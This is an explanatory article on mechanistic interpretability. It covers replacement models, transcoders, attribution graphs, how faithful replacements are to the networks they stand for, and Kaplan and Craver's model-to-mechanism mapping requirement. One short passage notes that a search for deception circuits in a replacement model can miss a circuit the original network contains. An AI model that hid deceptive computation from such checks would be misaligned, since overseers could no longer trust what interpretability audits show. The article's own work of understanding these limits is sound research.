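# When a Replacement Model Explains a Neural Network: Model-to-Mechanism Mapping and How-Possibly Explanations

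## Background: matching a behaviour and explaining it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Engineers write the training procedure, but training sets a network's numerical weights, and nobody chooses what those weights compute. Because the computation is hard to read directly, researchers often train a second, more readable network, called a replacement model, to imitate parts of the original. They then study the replacement to draw conclusions about the original.

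That last step needs a justification, because a replacement can give the same outputs as the original but compute them differently. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that an explanation drawn from a replacement is first an explanation of the replacement. It holds for the original only if the replacement is faithful to it. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, discusses this problem in terms of mechanistic faithfulness, the degree to which a replacement uses the same mechanism as the network it stands for. Philosophers of neuroscience faced a similar problem with models of the brain, and one of their answers, the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement, offers a standard for judging the newer tools.

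### Phenomena, mechanisms and models

A phenomenon is the behaviour that an explanation is meant to account for, such as a network completing a given prompt with a given word. A mechanism consists of parts and activities organised so that they produce the phenomenon. This usage owes much to *Thinking about mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), which defines mechanisms as organised entities and activities that produce regular changes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), most philosophers now use a more minimal definition that drops "regular", so something can count as a mechanism even if it works only once.

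A mechanism differs from a heap because its parts are organised. They interact and together do something that none of them could do alone, whereas the weight of a heap of stones is just the sum of the weights of the stones. The phenomenon also determines the mechanism's boundaries. A component that does not contribute to the phenomenon is not part of its mechanism, even if it is close to components that do.

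In machine learning, the word "model" usually means the trained network itself, while in the philosophy of science it means a representation of a target, as a set of equations may represent a nerve cell. A replacement model is a model in both senses, because it is a trained network that researchers use to represent another network.

Sorting programs, which Olah uses as a comparison, show how a single behaviour can have several mechanisms. Suppose a program receives the list 3, 1, 4, 1 and returns 1, 1, 3, 4. Selection sort does this by finding the smallest number in the list, swapping it into first place, and repeating the process on the rest. Counting sort never compares two numbers. In its simplest form, it goes through the list once, keeping a tally for each possible value, here the whole numbers from 1 to 4. It then writes out each value as many times as it was counted.

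| Stage | Selection sort: the list | Counting sort: tallies for 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 1, 4, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| After step 1 | 1, 3, 4, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| After step 2 | 1, 1, 4, 3 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| After step 3 | 1, 1, 3, 4 | 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| After step 4 | (finished) | 2, 0, 1, 1 |
| Output | 1, 1, 3, 4 | 1, 1, 3, 4 |

The two programs return the same output for any list that contains only whole numbers from 1 to 4, but they can be distinguished by interfering with them as they run or by giving them an unusual input. If someone pauses counting sort after step 4 and changes the tally for 2 from 0 to 1, the output becomes 1, 1, 2, 3, 4. Selection sort has no such tally to change. Selection sort can also sort the list 3, 1, 2.5, 1, while counting sort fails because it has no tally for 2.5. A person who had studied counting sort as a stand-in for selection sort would have predicted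 the output correctly on every ordinary list, but would have wrongly predicted that selection sort fails on this one.

Behaviour beyond the final answer still carries information about mechanism. Doubling the length of a list roughly quadruples the number of comparisons in selection sort, but only about doubles the work of counting sort when the range of values stays fixed, so running time gives a clue to which algorithm is in use. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) accept in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that many algorithms can compute the same input-output function, but they object to treating "behavioural" and "mechanistic" research as rivals, since errors in edge cases and patterns of breakdown can be characteristic of a particular algorithm.

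Intermediate states give even more information about the mechanism. Olah remarks that if two sorting programs had to have the same memory contents after every step, they would probably have to be the same program. Researchers train many replacement models to match the original at each layer as well as at the end, which rules out some different mechanisms but not all.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). Each layer then adds something to the vector at each position, and this running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication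 channel because it does no processing itself and the layers affect one another only through what they add to it and read from it.

Each block of the network contains an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron). If $h$ is the residual stream on entry, and if one leaves out some rescaling known as normalisation, the block computes

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

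The residual stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vectors and everything that earlier layers have added. Because it is a sum, researchers can ask how much a given component contributed to a later one.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several attention heads working in parallel, and Elhage and colleagues show that the work of a head splits into two separable parts. One part settles where to look: for each position $t$, the head computes a weight $A_{t,j}$ for every position $j$ up to and including $t$, and these weights add up to one. The other part settles what to move: the head multiplies the vector $x_j$ at each of those positions by fixed matrices, $W_V$ and then $W_O$, which pick out some of its content. The head adds to position $t$ the weighted sum

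$$\sum_j A_{t,j}\, W_O W_V\, x_j.$$

For example, given the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", an attention head at the last position might put most of its weight on "Dallas" and copy information about the city's location to that position.

An MLP layer moves nothing between positions. It applies the same transformation to each position separately,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2,$$

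where $W_1$, $W_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned weights and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The numbers that come out of $\sigma$ are the activations of the layer's neurons. There are typically about four times as many neurons in the layer as there are dimensions in the residual stream. MLP layers have been the harder part to understand: Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their analysis, explaining that they had had much less success with them. Transcoders, the replacement components behind much recent work, are stand-ins for exactly these layers.

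After the last block, the network converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. For the Dallas prompt, the phenomenon to be explained is that "Austin" gets the highest logit.

### Neurons, features and superposition

Neurons in a neural network seldom respond to only one recognisable thing. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues in which neurons in a small language model responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic. Its activation is hard to interpret, because a high value could mean any of them. Interpretation would be easier in the ideal image classifier that *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes, where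 one neuron would fire only for the colour red and another only for a left-facing curve.

A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In a plane, only two directions can be perpendicular to each other, so a network that kept all its features perpendicular could store only two. A network can store many more if the directions only have to be nearly perpendicular, because large spaces have many such directions. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of how a network's internal state governs the language of its output, uses a 2,048-dimensional space, in which a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one. Features stored this way interfere with each other somewhat, but this does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

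The superposition hypothesis is popular but unproven for large language models. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that the presence of polysemantic neurons does not establish superposition. They cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even with enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

A feature of a neural network is a direction or learned unit that responds to some recognisable property of the input or output. Williams and colleagues observe that researchers sometimes use "feature" for the thing inside the network and sometimes for the property it represents. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. The vehicle of a "Texas feature" is a direction in a space of activations, and its content is the state of Texas. The distinction matters for replacement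 models because two networks might both represent Texas with quite different vehicles.

To find features, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder. This is a small auxiliary network that takes an activation vector $h$, turns it into a much longer list of numbers $z$, and then tries to rebuild $h$ from $z$. Training adjusts it to minimise

$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1,$$

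where $D$ is the part that does the rebuilding. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in $z$, with $\lambda$ setting how heavily they count, and so pushes most of them to zero. What remains is a description of each activation as a combination of a few directions out of a large dictionary, and many of these directions turn out to be easy to interpret.

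However, that formula does not reward interpretability. Šekrst and Geld stress that a person or another AI system names each direction afterwards, by writing down what the inputs that activate it most have in common. A label can predict the activations well even if it describes only something that often accompanies what the direction tracks.

### Ablation and steering

A feature that is active whenever a network gives a certain answer may help cause that answer, or it may be a by-product. To find out, researchers intervene by changing the feature's activation during the computation and looking at the effect on the output. Ablation removes the feature's contribution, while steering adds to it or replaces it with something else.

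Both are simple operations when the feature is a direction $d$ of length one. *Steering the Language Axis* uses the formulas

$$\text{ablation: } h' = h - \big((h-\mu)^{\top} d\big)\,d, \qquad \text{steering: } h' = h + \alpha\,\Delta\,d,$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation, $\Delta$ is the typical distance along $d$ between one language and another, and $\alpha$ is the chosen strength. Take the two-dimensional activation (3, 4), let $d$ point along the first coordinate, and suppose that this coordinate is 1 on average. Ablation gives (1, 4): the first coordinate returns to its average and the second stays as it was. Steering with a total push of 2 gives (5, 4). The same study also pushes the activation by the same amount in random directions. If random pushes changed the output just as much, the effect would say little about $d$ in particular.

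The best-known demonstration of steering is *Golden Gate Claude*, a version of Anthropic's language model Claude. Anthropic researchers found a feature in the model that became active in response to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they increased the feature's activation, Claude's replies began to centre on the bridge.

An experiment by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, bears more directly on replacement models. As Šekrst and Geld recount it, the researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and used a replacement model to trace how it reached the answer. A Texas feature became active before the network produced "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and substituted one for California, the network answered "Sacramento". This result gives the replacement considerable support, because the answer came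 from the original network, and a replacement that misdescribed the computation would tend to predict effects that don't appear. But the features the researchers manipulated belonged to the replacement, so for Šekrst and Geld the test reduces the doubt about the replacement without removing it.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

The make-up of a network's training data is called its distribution. Inputs that resemble the training data are on-distribution, and inputs that differ from it systematically are off-distribution. For example, a list containing 2.5 is off-distribution for a program that has only been given whole numbers.

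A replacement model may work the way the original network does, or it may only give the same results on the inputs that researchers have tried. The difference matters little to someone interested only in those inputs, but it matters to anyone who uses the replacement to predict what the network will do on new ones. Olah's main worry is that a replacement can have features that are easy to interpret and a low error on familiar data, yet compute its results by a mechanism that behaves differently from the network's on other data.

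Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) measured this kind of divergence in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers on sequences of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep, and scored them on predicting the closing brackets. They then simplified the second attention layer, for example by reducing the vectors that determine which positions it attends to from 32 dimensions to as few as four. On bracket patterns like those in training, the four-dimensional version made almost exactly the same predictions as the original. On patterns absent from training, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified version's predictions differed considerably. An analyst relying on the simplified version would have underestimated the network's ability.

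A simplified network can also overstate how well the original generalises. When Friedman and colleagues instead made the layer put all its attention on the single highest-scoring position, the altered network did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than any in training. They also found gaps between the original and simplified versions of larger networks, which they trained to predict the next character of Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go.

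The bracket networks were tiny, and the stand-ins were compressed versions of the originals, whereas a transcoder is a separately trained component. We can therefore infer little from the size of the gaps about transcoders in large language models. But the stand-ins diverged from the originals even though they kept most of the original weights, so it is hard to assume that a separately trained replacement will do better.

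Researchers sometimes treat close agreement as enough to show that a replacement model is adequate. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) searched networks of several sizes for circuits, sets of connected components that together carry out a task, and did not find one kind in the smallest network. The replacement model for that network matched 98.7% of its next-token predictions, and the paper concluded that a poor replacement was not the reason for the missing circuits. Agreement that high shows that the replacement predicts the network's outputs well on the tested prompts, but the network could still reach some of those outputs through a circuit that the replacement lacks.

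Barez and colleagues raise the same difficulty for safety checks. Suppose researchers look in a replacement model for circuits that produce deception and find none. The original network may still contain one, because the two models can compute the same answers in different ways. The search shows only that the researchers could not find such a circuit in the replacement.

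## How a replacement model and its attribution graph are built

To build a replacement model, researchers train substitutes for a network's MLP layers and swap them in, leaving the attention layers unchanged. They can then trace a single answer back through the substitutes and draw the result as an attribution graph.

### Transcoders

The stand-in is a transcoder, a wide network with few active units that learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Other researchers had proposed the idea earlier, but Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, gave it its first thorough study. For an MLP input $x$, their transcoder computes

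$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. The feature's encoder vector, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, determines which inputs activate it. Its decoder vector, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is what it adds to the output when it is active. Training minimises

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1.$$

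This is nearly the same formula as for a sparse autoencoder, but an autoencoder reconstructs its own input, so it describes only what is present at one point in the network. A transcoder predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it also gives a possible account of the computation in between.

Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a feature for Polish surnames. Suppose sparse autoencoders have found this feature before an MLP layer and another feature after it. An experiment on one sentence may show that the first helps to activate the second. But the effect passes through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the strength of the connection varies with the input. The experiment therefore does not show whether a feature for English surnames would have the same effect, or whether the Polish one would have any effect in another sentence.

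With transcoders in place of the MLP layers, the direct contribution of feature $i$ to feature $j$ in a later layer, at the same position in the text, is

$$z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j),$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder vector of $i$ and $e_j$ is the encoder vector of $j$. Only the activation $z_i(x)$ depends on the prompt. The product $d_i \cdot e_j$ stays fixed once training ends, so researchers can examine a connection without choosing a prompt at all. Dunefsky and colleagues used a similar calculation to find which tokens contribute most to one early feature in GPT-2 small. The list included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", and they concluded that the feature generally responds to Polish surnames.

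Dunefsky and colleagues say the fixed product describes the original MLP layers only if the transcoders are faithful to them.

Transcoder features seem at least as easy to interpret as sparse autoencoder features. In a blind comparison of 50 features of each kind, Dunefsky and colleagues found a recognisable pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found a clearer advantage using automated scores. They also tested skip transcoders, which add a linear shortcut from input to output. Patching a skip transcoder into the language model Gemma 2 2B raised its prediction loss by 0.53%, compared with 1.60% for a sparse autoencoder.

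### Cross-layer transcoders

The simplest way to cover a whole network is to train a separate transcoder for each layer, a per-layer transcoder (PLT). The resulting explanations can be long, because several layers in a row often strengthen the same piece of information. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", for example, the PLTs in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) produced a path of length seven that consisted entirely of Copenhagen features.

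They therefore used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With the CLT, features in layer 1 replace the whole chain in the Copenhagen example. This shortens the explanation, but the replacement model then has connections that the original lacks.

Let $x^\ell$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ the output of the original MLP there. The CLT computes its feature activations $a^\ell$ and its estimate $\hat y^\ell$ as

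$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\,a^k.$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The estimate for layer 3, for example, adds up contributions from the features of layers 1, 2 and 3, each through its own decoder matrix. Training minimises the sum of a reconstruction loss and a sparsity penalty:

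$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat y^\ell - y^\ell\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\, a_i^\ell\big).$$

Here $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is the concatenation of feature $i$'s decoder vectors, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are hyperparameters. The tanh function rises from zero and levels off at one, so the penalty roughly counts the active features. An ordinary L1 penalty keeps growing with the activation, so it also shrinks the activations of features that remain active. The penalty multiplies each activation by the length of the concatenated decoder vector. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by making activations smaller and decoder vectors longer, without changing the output.

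CLTs take a lot of compute to train. A network with 36 layers needs 36 decoder matrices for PLTs but 666 for a CLT, because each layer needs one for itself and one for every later layer. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT on one H100 graphics processor would take about 210 hours for Gemma 2 2B with two million features, and about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version with five million features.

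Sparsity is also hard to control with a penalty, because researchers cannot predict how many features will be active when training ends. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead fix the number in advance in *Cross-Layer TopK*. For each token, their CLT ranks the features of all layers together and keeps the top 360, an average of ten for each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base. Training determines how many each layer gets. Most of layers 10 to 22 received 12 to 14 features each, while the last layer received fewer than one on average.

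### From the replacement model to the local replacement model

A replacement model is the original network with the CLT's estimate $\hat y^\ell$ in place of every MLP output. The attention layers work as usual. The CLT was trained on activations from the original network, but in the replacement model its errors in earlier layers alter the activations it receives, so errors can build up from layer to layer.

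Since the replacement model often gives a different answer from the original, Ameisen and colleagues do not base their explanations on it directly. For each prompt they build a local replacement model, which differs from the replacement model in two ways:

1. They run the original network on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the denominators that it uses for normalisation. The local model reuses these recorded values instead of computing its own.
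2. At every layer and position, they calculate the error $\varepsilon^\ell = y^\ell - \hat y^\ell$ and add it to the CLT's output as a constant.

The output of each replaced layer is now $\hat y^\ell + \varepsilon^\ell = y^\ell$, so on this prompt every activation and every logit equals the original model's. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) build local replacement models for an image generator in the same way, and note that none of the substitutions changes the output for the chosen input.

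This exact agreement holds by construction, so it is not evidence that the two models share a mechanism. A transcoder whose features never became active would achieve it too, because the error would equal the entire MLP output. The agreement also does not extend to other inputs. Suppose an MLP outputs 5 on some prompt and the transcoder outputs 4, so the stored error is 1 and the total is 5. If a change earlier in the network would raise the MLP's output to 9 but the transcoder's only to 6, the local model gives 6 + 1 = 7 instead of 9.

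Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but diverges from it elsewhere. They use perturbation experiments to test whether the replacement model's mechanisms match those of the original network.

### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph depicts the computation of the local replacement model on one prompt. It has four types of node:

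- Input nodes stand for the tokens of the prompt.
- Feature nodes stand for active features, with a separate node for each position at which a feature is active.
- Error nodes stand for the errors $\varepsilon^\ell$. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones.
- Output nodes stand for the logits of likely next tokens.

An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} e_t^{\top} J_{\ell\to\ell_t}\, d_s^{\,\ell},$$

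where $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature and $w_{s\to t}$ is called the virtual weight. The vector $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is what the source adds to the MLP output of layer $\ell$ for each unit of activation, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The sum runs over the layers from the source's own layer up to the last one before the target's.

The Jacobian $J$ is a table of derivatives that shows how much each number at the target's location changes for a small change in each number at the source's location. Researchers compute it in the original network with stopped gradients, treating the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation denominators as constants. This leaves only linear routes. Along each route, a vector either stays in the residual stream unchanged or passes through an attention head, which multiplies it by the head's matrices and the recorded attention weight.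 The Jacobian is the sum of all these routes.

A small example shows both kinds of route. Let the source have activation 2 and decoder vector (1, 0), and let the target, one layer later at the same position, have encoder vector (0.5, 1). The route through the residual stream contributes (1, 0) · (0.5, 1) = 0.5 to the virtual weight. Suppose an attention head between them turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) and puts an attention weight of 0.4 on its own position. This route contributes 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. The virtual weight is therefore 0.9, and the edge weight is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. This edge weight is specific to the prompt, because on another prompt the same head might put no weight on that position, and the edge weight would then be 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 even if the source were just as active.

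Because everything between features is linear, the incoming edges of a feature add up exactly to its preactivation, the number that JumpReLU receives:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s\to t}.$$

Sparse autoencoders do not allow such exact accounting across an MLP layer, which is the main reason for using transcoders here. The tradeoff is that the attention patterns are fixed inputs to the graph, so the graph does not explain them.

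### Completing an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues introduce their graphs with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their 18-layer research model completes with "DAG". The phenomenon to be explained is that token's high logit.

Many of the active features play nearly the same role on this prompt. For example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts and capitalisations, but here it matters only that the word starts with D. The researchers group such features by hand into supernodes and draw the graph between these groups.

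In the simplified graph, three main paths start from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Attention heads carry information from each word to the last position, where it activates features that promote the word's first letter in the right place in the acronym. The researchers label these features "say D_", "say _A" and so on. Features for "Digital" and "Analytics" feed into a "say DA_" group, and the paths meet in a "say DAG" group that raises the "DAG" logit. The word groups also have direct edges to the logit, with no other MLP features in between.

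Other features in the graph activate when the text is inside an acronym, or when an acronym starts with N. These also raise the logit, which makes sense because the network has to complete an acronym that already begins with N. The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by affecting where the attention heads attend, which the graph would not show.

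The supernode labels and groupings are human interpretations. It is still only a hypothesis that the original network also goes through a "say DA_" stage, although the path is easy to believe in this case.

### Influence and pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers keep only the parts that matter most for the output. To measure how much each part matters, Ameisen and colleagues replace every edge weight with its absolute value and then rescale each node's incoming edges so they add up to one. For example, incoming edges of 4 and −1 become 0.8 and 0.2, so the rescaled weights no longer show which edges support a node and which inhibit it.

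If the matrix $A$ holds the rescaled weights, then $A^2$ holds the strengths of all two-step paths, $A^3$ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of every node on every other is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

Consider a toy graph with one token, one feature A, two error nodes and one logit. Its rescaled edges are as follows:

- Feature A receives 0.8 from the token and 0.2 from the first error node.
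- The logit receives 0.6 from A, 0.1 from the token and 0.3 from the second error node.

The strength of a path is the product of its edges, so the token's path through A has strength 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

| Node | Direct influence on the logit | Influence through A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.60 | none | 0.60 |
| Token | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Second error node | 0.30 | none | 0.30 |
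| First error node | none | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The token and the two error nodes are the graph's starting points, and their total influences on the logit add up to one. The token accounts for 58% and the errors for 42%. A's 0.60 is not part of this sum because A only passes on influence it receives.

To prune the graph, Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by total influence and by default keep those that together account for about 80% of it. They then prune the remaining edges similarly, with a threshold of 98%. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. For another acronym prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes, while a threshold of 95% left 236.

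In the toy graph, the four totals add up to 1.60. A makes up 37.5% of this, A and the token together make up about 74%, and the second error node brings the share to 92.5%. The pseudocode in *Circuit Tracing* keeps nodes only while the running share is at most 80%, so it would keep A and the token and remove both error nodes. The pruned graph would show a path from the token through A to the answer, but not the errors' 42%. When Ameisen and colleagues score a pruned graph for completeness, they count the removed nodes as errors.

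### How closely replacement models match

Without the added errors, agreement between a replacement model and the original becomes informative again. Researchers usually report one of two measures. Top-token agreement is the share of cases in which both models rank the same next token first. Reconstruction error is the share of the variation in the MLP outputs that the transcoder misses. A perfect transcoder would score 0%, and one that always output the average would score 100%.

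*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents software for training CLTs, and *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* uses PLTs for four Qwen-3 models. Both papers also report figures for open models.

| Source | Network and replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model, CLT with 10 million features | About 50% top-token agreement; 11.5% reconstruction error |
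| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku, CLT with 30 million features | 21.7% reconstruction error |
| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, CLTs | About 20–30% reconstruction error |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base, CLTs with 32,768 features per layer | 27.1–32.2% reconstruction error |
| *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* | Qwen-3 from 0.6B to 14B, PLTs with 163,840 features per layer | 97.3–98.7% top-token agreement |

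The 50% and 98% agreement rates are hard to compare because the prompts were very different. Ameisen and colleagues left out easy tokens by testing only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. When the top two tokens have probabilities of 40% and 38%, a slight error can swap them, whereas at 95% and 2% even a poor replacement will usually agree. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* used 50 prompts for each of three tasks, all ending in the opening of a fixed data format. In one task, the network only had to choose among four commands. The description of the test also does not specify whether the replacement included the error terms. If it did, near-perfect agreement would be unremarkable.

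*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compared a reasoning model with its base model on five million tokens of the reasoning model's own text. The two chose the same top token 60.8% of the time, although nobody had trained the base model to imitate the reasoning model. This suggests that ordinary tokens are often easy to match, so 50% agreement on selected hard tokens may be a better result than 60% on all tokens.

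The figures also depend on how much of the network the researchers replace and how they test the replacement. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image classifier performed almost normally with transcoders in its late layers, but got worse when transcoders replaced the MLPs in all layers for all parts of the image. PLTs and CLTs behaved much alike in this test, whereas in the 18-layer model CLTs matched the original's top token more often than PLTs did. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that when the test procedure differed from the training procedure, replacements trained end to end coped less well than the team's own method, which splits up a network's weights.

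The type of transcoder affects the error even on the same network and data. For Qwen3-8B-Base, Zhuo and colleagues measured an error of 32.2% with JumpReLU and 27.1% with their own selection rule, although the JumpReLU version used more active features. About 41% of the JumpReLU version's features had stopped activating, compared with 3% for the other version. Error also varies widely between layers, and an explanation that runs through the middle of the network relies on the least accurate part of the replacement. With ten active features in every layer, the error was about 5–12% in the first few layers, above 40% in layers 15 to 19, and below 4% in the last.

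A replacement with a lower reconstruction error can match the network's outputs less well than one with a higher error. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active of the original neurons in Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear map to correct the result. This replacement reproduced the network's next-token probabilities better than transcoders did, despite a substantially higher reconstruction error. They conclude that some of the structure that transcoders capture does not affect the network's behaviour.

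## The model-to-mechanism mapping requirement

Agreement rates and reconstruction errors measure how closely a replacement reproduces the original network's numbers. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a model can reproduce its data very well and still only redescribe the phenomenon. Their model-to-mechanism mapping requirement, or 3M, says that a model explains the phenomenon only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. Kaplan (2011), in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience*, makes the same case for computational models of the brain.

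The requirement has two clauses, which *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) quotes in full. In paraphrase:

- **Variables:** each variable in the model corresponds to something in the mechanism, such as a component, an activity, a property or a feature of its organisation.
- **Dependencies:** where the model makes one variable depend on another, perhaps through an equation, a causal relation holds between the corresponding components.

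A model can satisfy the clause on variables but not the one on dependencies. Suppose a network has internal states for Dallas, Texas and Austin, but the Dallas state activates the Austin state directly, and the Texas state is activated only as a by-product. A model in which the Texas state activates the Austin state has the right variables but a false dependency. Counting sort, as a model of selection sort, fails the clause on variables, because selection sort has nothing that corresponds to counting sort's tally.

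Kaplan and Craver wrote 3M for cognitive and systems neuroscience, so applying it to artificial networks extends it beyond its original scope.

### Finger movements and receptive fields

Kaplan and Craver test their requirement on two successful models. One describes what happens when people move their two index fingers from side to side. People can move them in a mirror-image pattern, or in an alternating pattern in which both fingers point left and then both point right. If they start with the alternating pattern and speed up, they suddenly switch to the mirror-image one. Haken, Kelso and Bunz published an equation for this in 1985, and *Movement Coordination* (2009) describes their model as the best known in its field and probably the most extensively tested. Its variable is the relative phase $\varphi$, which is 0 in the mirror-image pattern and $\pi$ in the alternating one:

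$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt} = -a\sin\varphi - 2b\sin 2\varphi.$$

The ratio $b/a$ falls as the fingers speed up. Near the alternating pattern, a small deviation $\delta$ changes at the rate $(a-4b)\,\delta$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, the rate is $-3\delta$, so the deviation dies out and the pattern is stable. If $b$ falls to $0.1$, the rate is $+0.6\delta$, so the deviation grows until the fingers reach the mirror-image pattern. Deviations from the mirror-image pattern change at the rate $-(a+4b)\,\delta$ and die out at any speed, which is why people who start with that pattern don't switch.

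Kaplan and Craver accept that the equation describes the behaviour well, but they object that $\varphi$ is a fact about the fingers, $a$ and $b$ are numbers chosen to fit the data, and none of the three stands for a muscle, a nerve or a brain region. The equation is therefore a phenomenological model. *Movement Coordination* reports that researchers have extended it to an arm and a leg, to a limb and a metronome, and to two different people. This last case supports Kaplan and Craver's point, because two people have no nerves in common, so the equation cannot identify the connections that coordinate one person's fingers. Some philosophers see this generality as a strength, and Zednik (2011) notes in *Nature of Dynamical Explanation* that they regularly use the model to argue that dynamical explanations need no mechanism.

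The other example concerns vision. A cell in the early visual system responds to light in a small area called its receptive field. In many of these cells, light at the centre of the area excites the cell and light in the surrounding ring inhibits it. The difference-of-Gaussians model describes this with two bell-shaped curves, one subtracted from the other:

$$R(x) = A_c\,e^{-(x/r_c)^2} - A_s\,e^{-(x/r_s)^2},$$

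where $x$ is the distance from the centre. For example, let the centre curve have height 10 and width 1, and let the surround curve have height 3 and width 3. A spot of light at the centre then gives 10 − 3 = 7, and a spot at distance 2 gives about 0.2 − 1.9 = −1.7.

The minus sign does not show which cells do the inhibiting, or whether there is a separate inhibitory pathway. Einevoll and Heggelund later addressed this in part with models of cells in the thalamus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex. Their equations have separate terms for excitation from the retina and inhibition by neighbouring cells, so an anatomist could check whether those connections exist. Kaplan holds that the mechanistic view makes sense of this kind of refinement.

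### Prediction and explanation

Kaplan and Craver use the name "predictivism" for the view that a model explains because it predicts. As Gervais describes it, the predictivist derives a system's future states from regularities and earlier conditions, and counts the derivation as an explanation. A falling barometer is a familiar counterexample. It predicts a storm, but a change in air pressure causes both, and Siegel and Craver (2023) point out in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* that the storm would come even if someone smashed every barometer.

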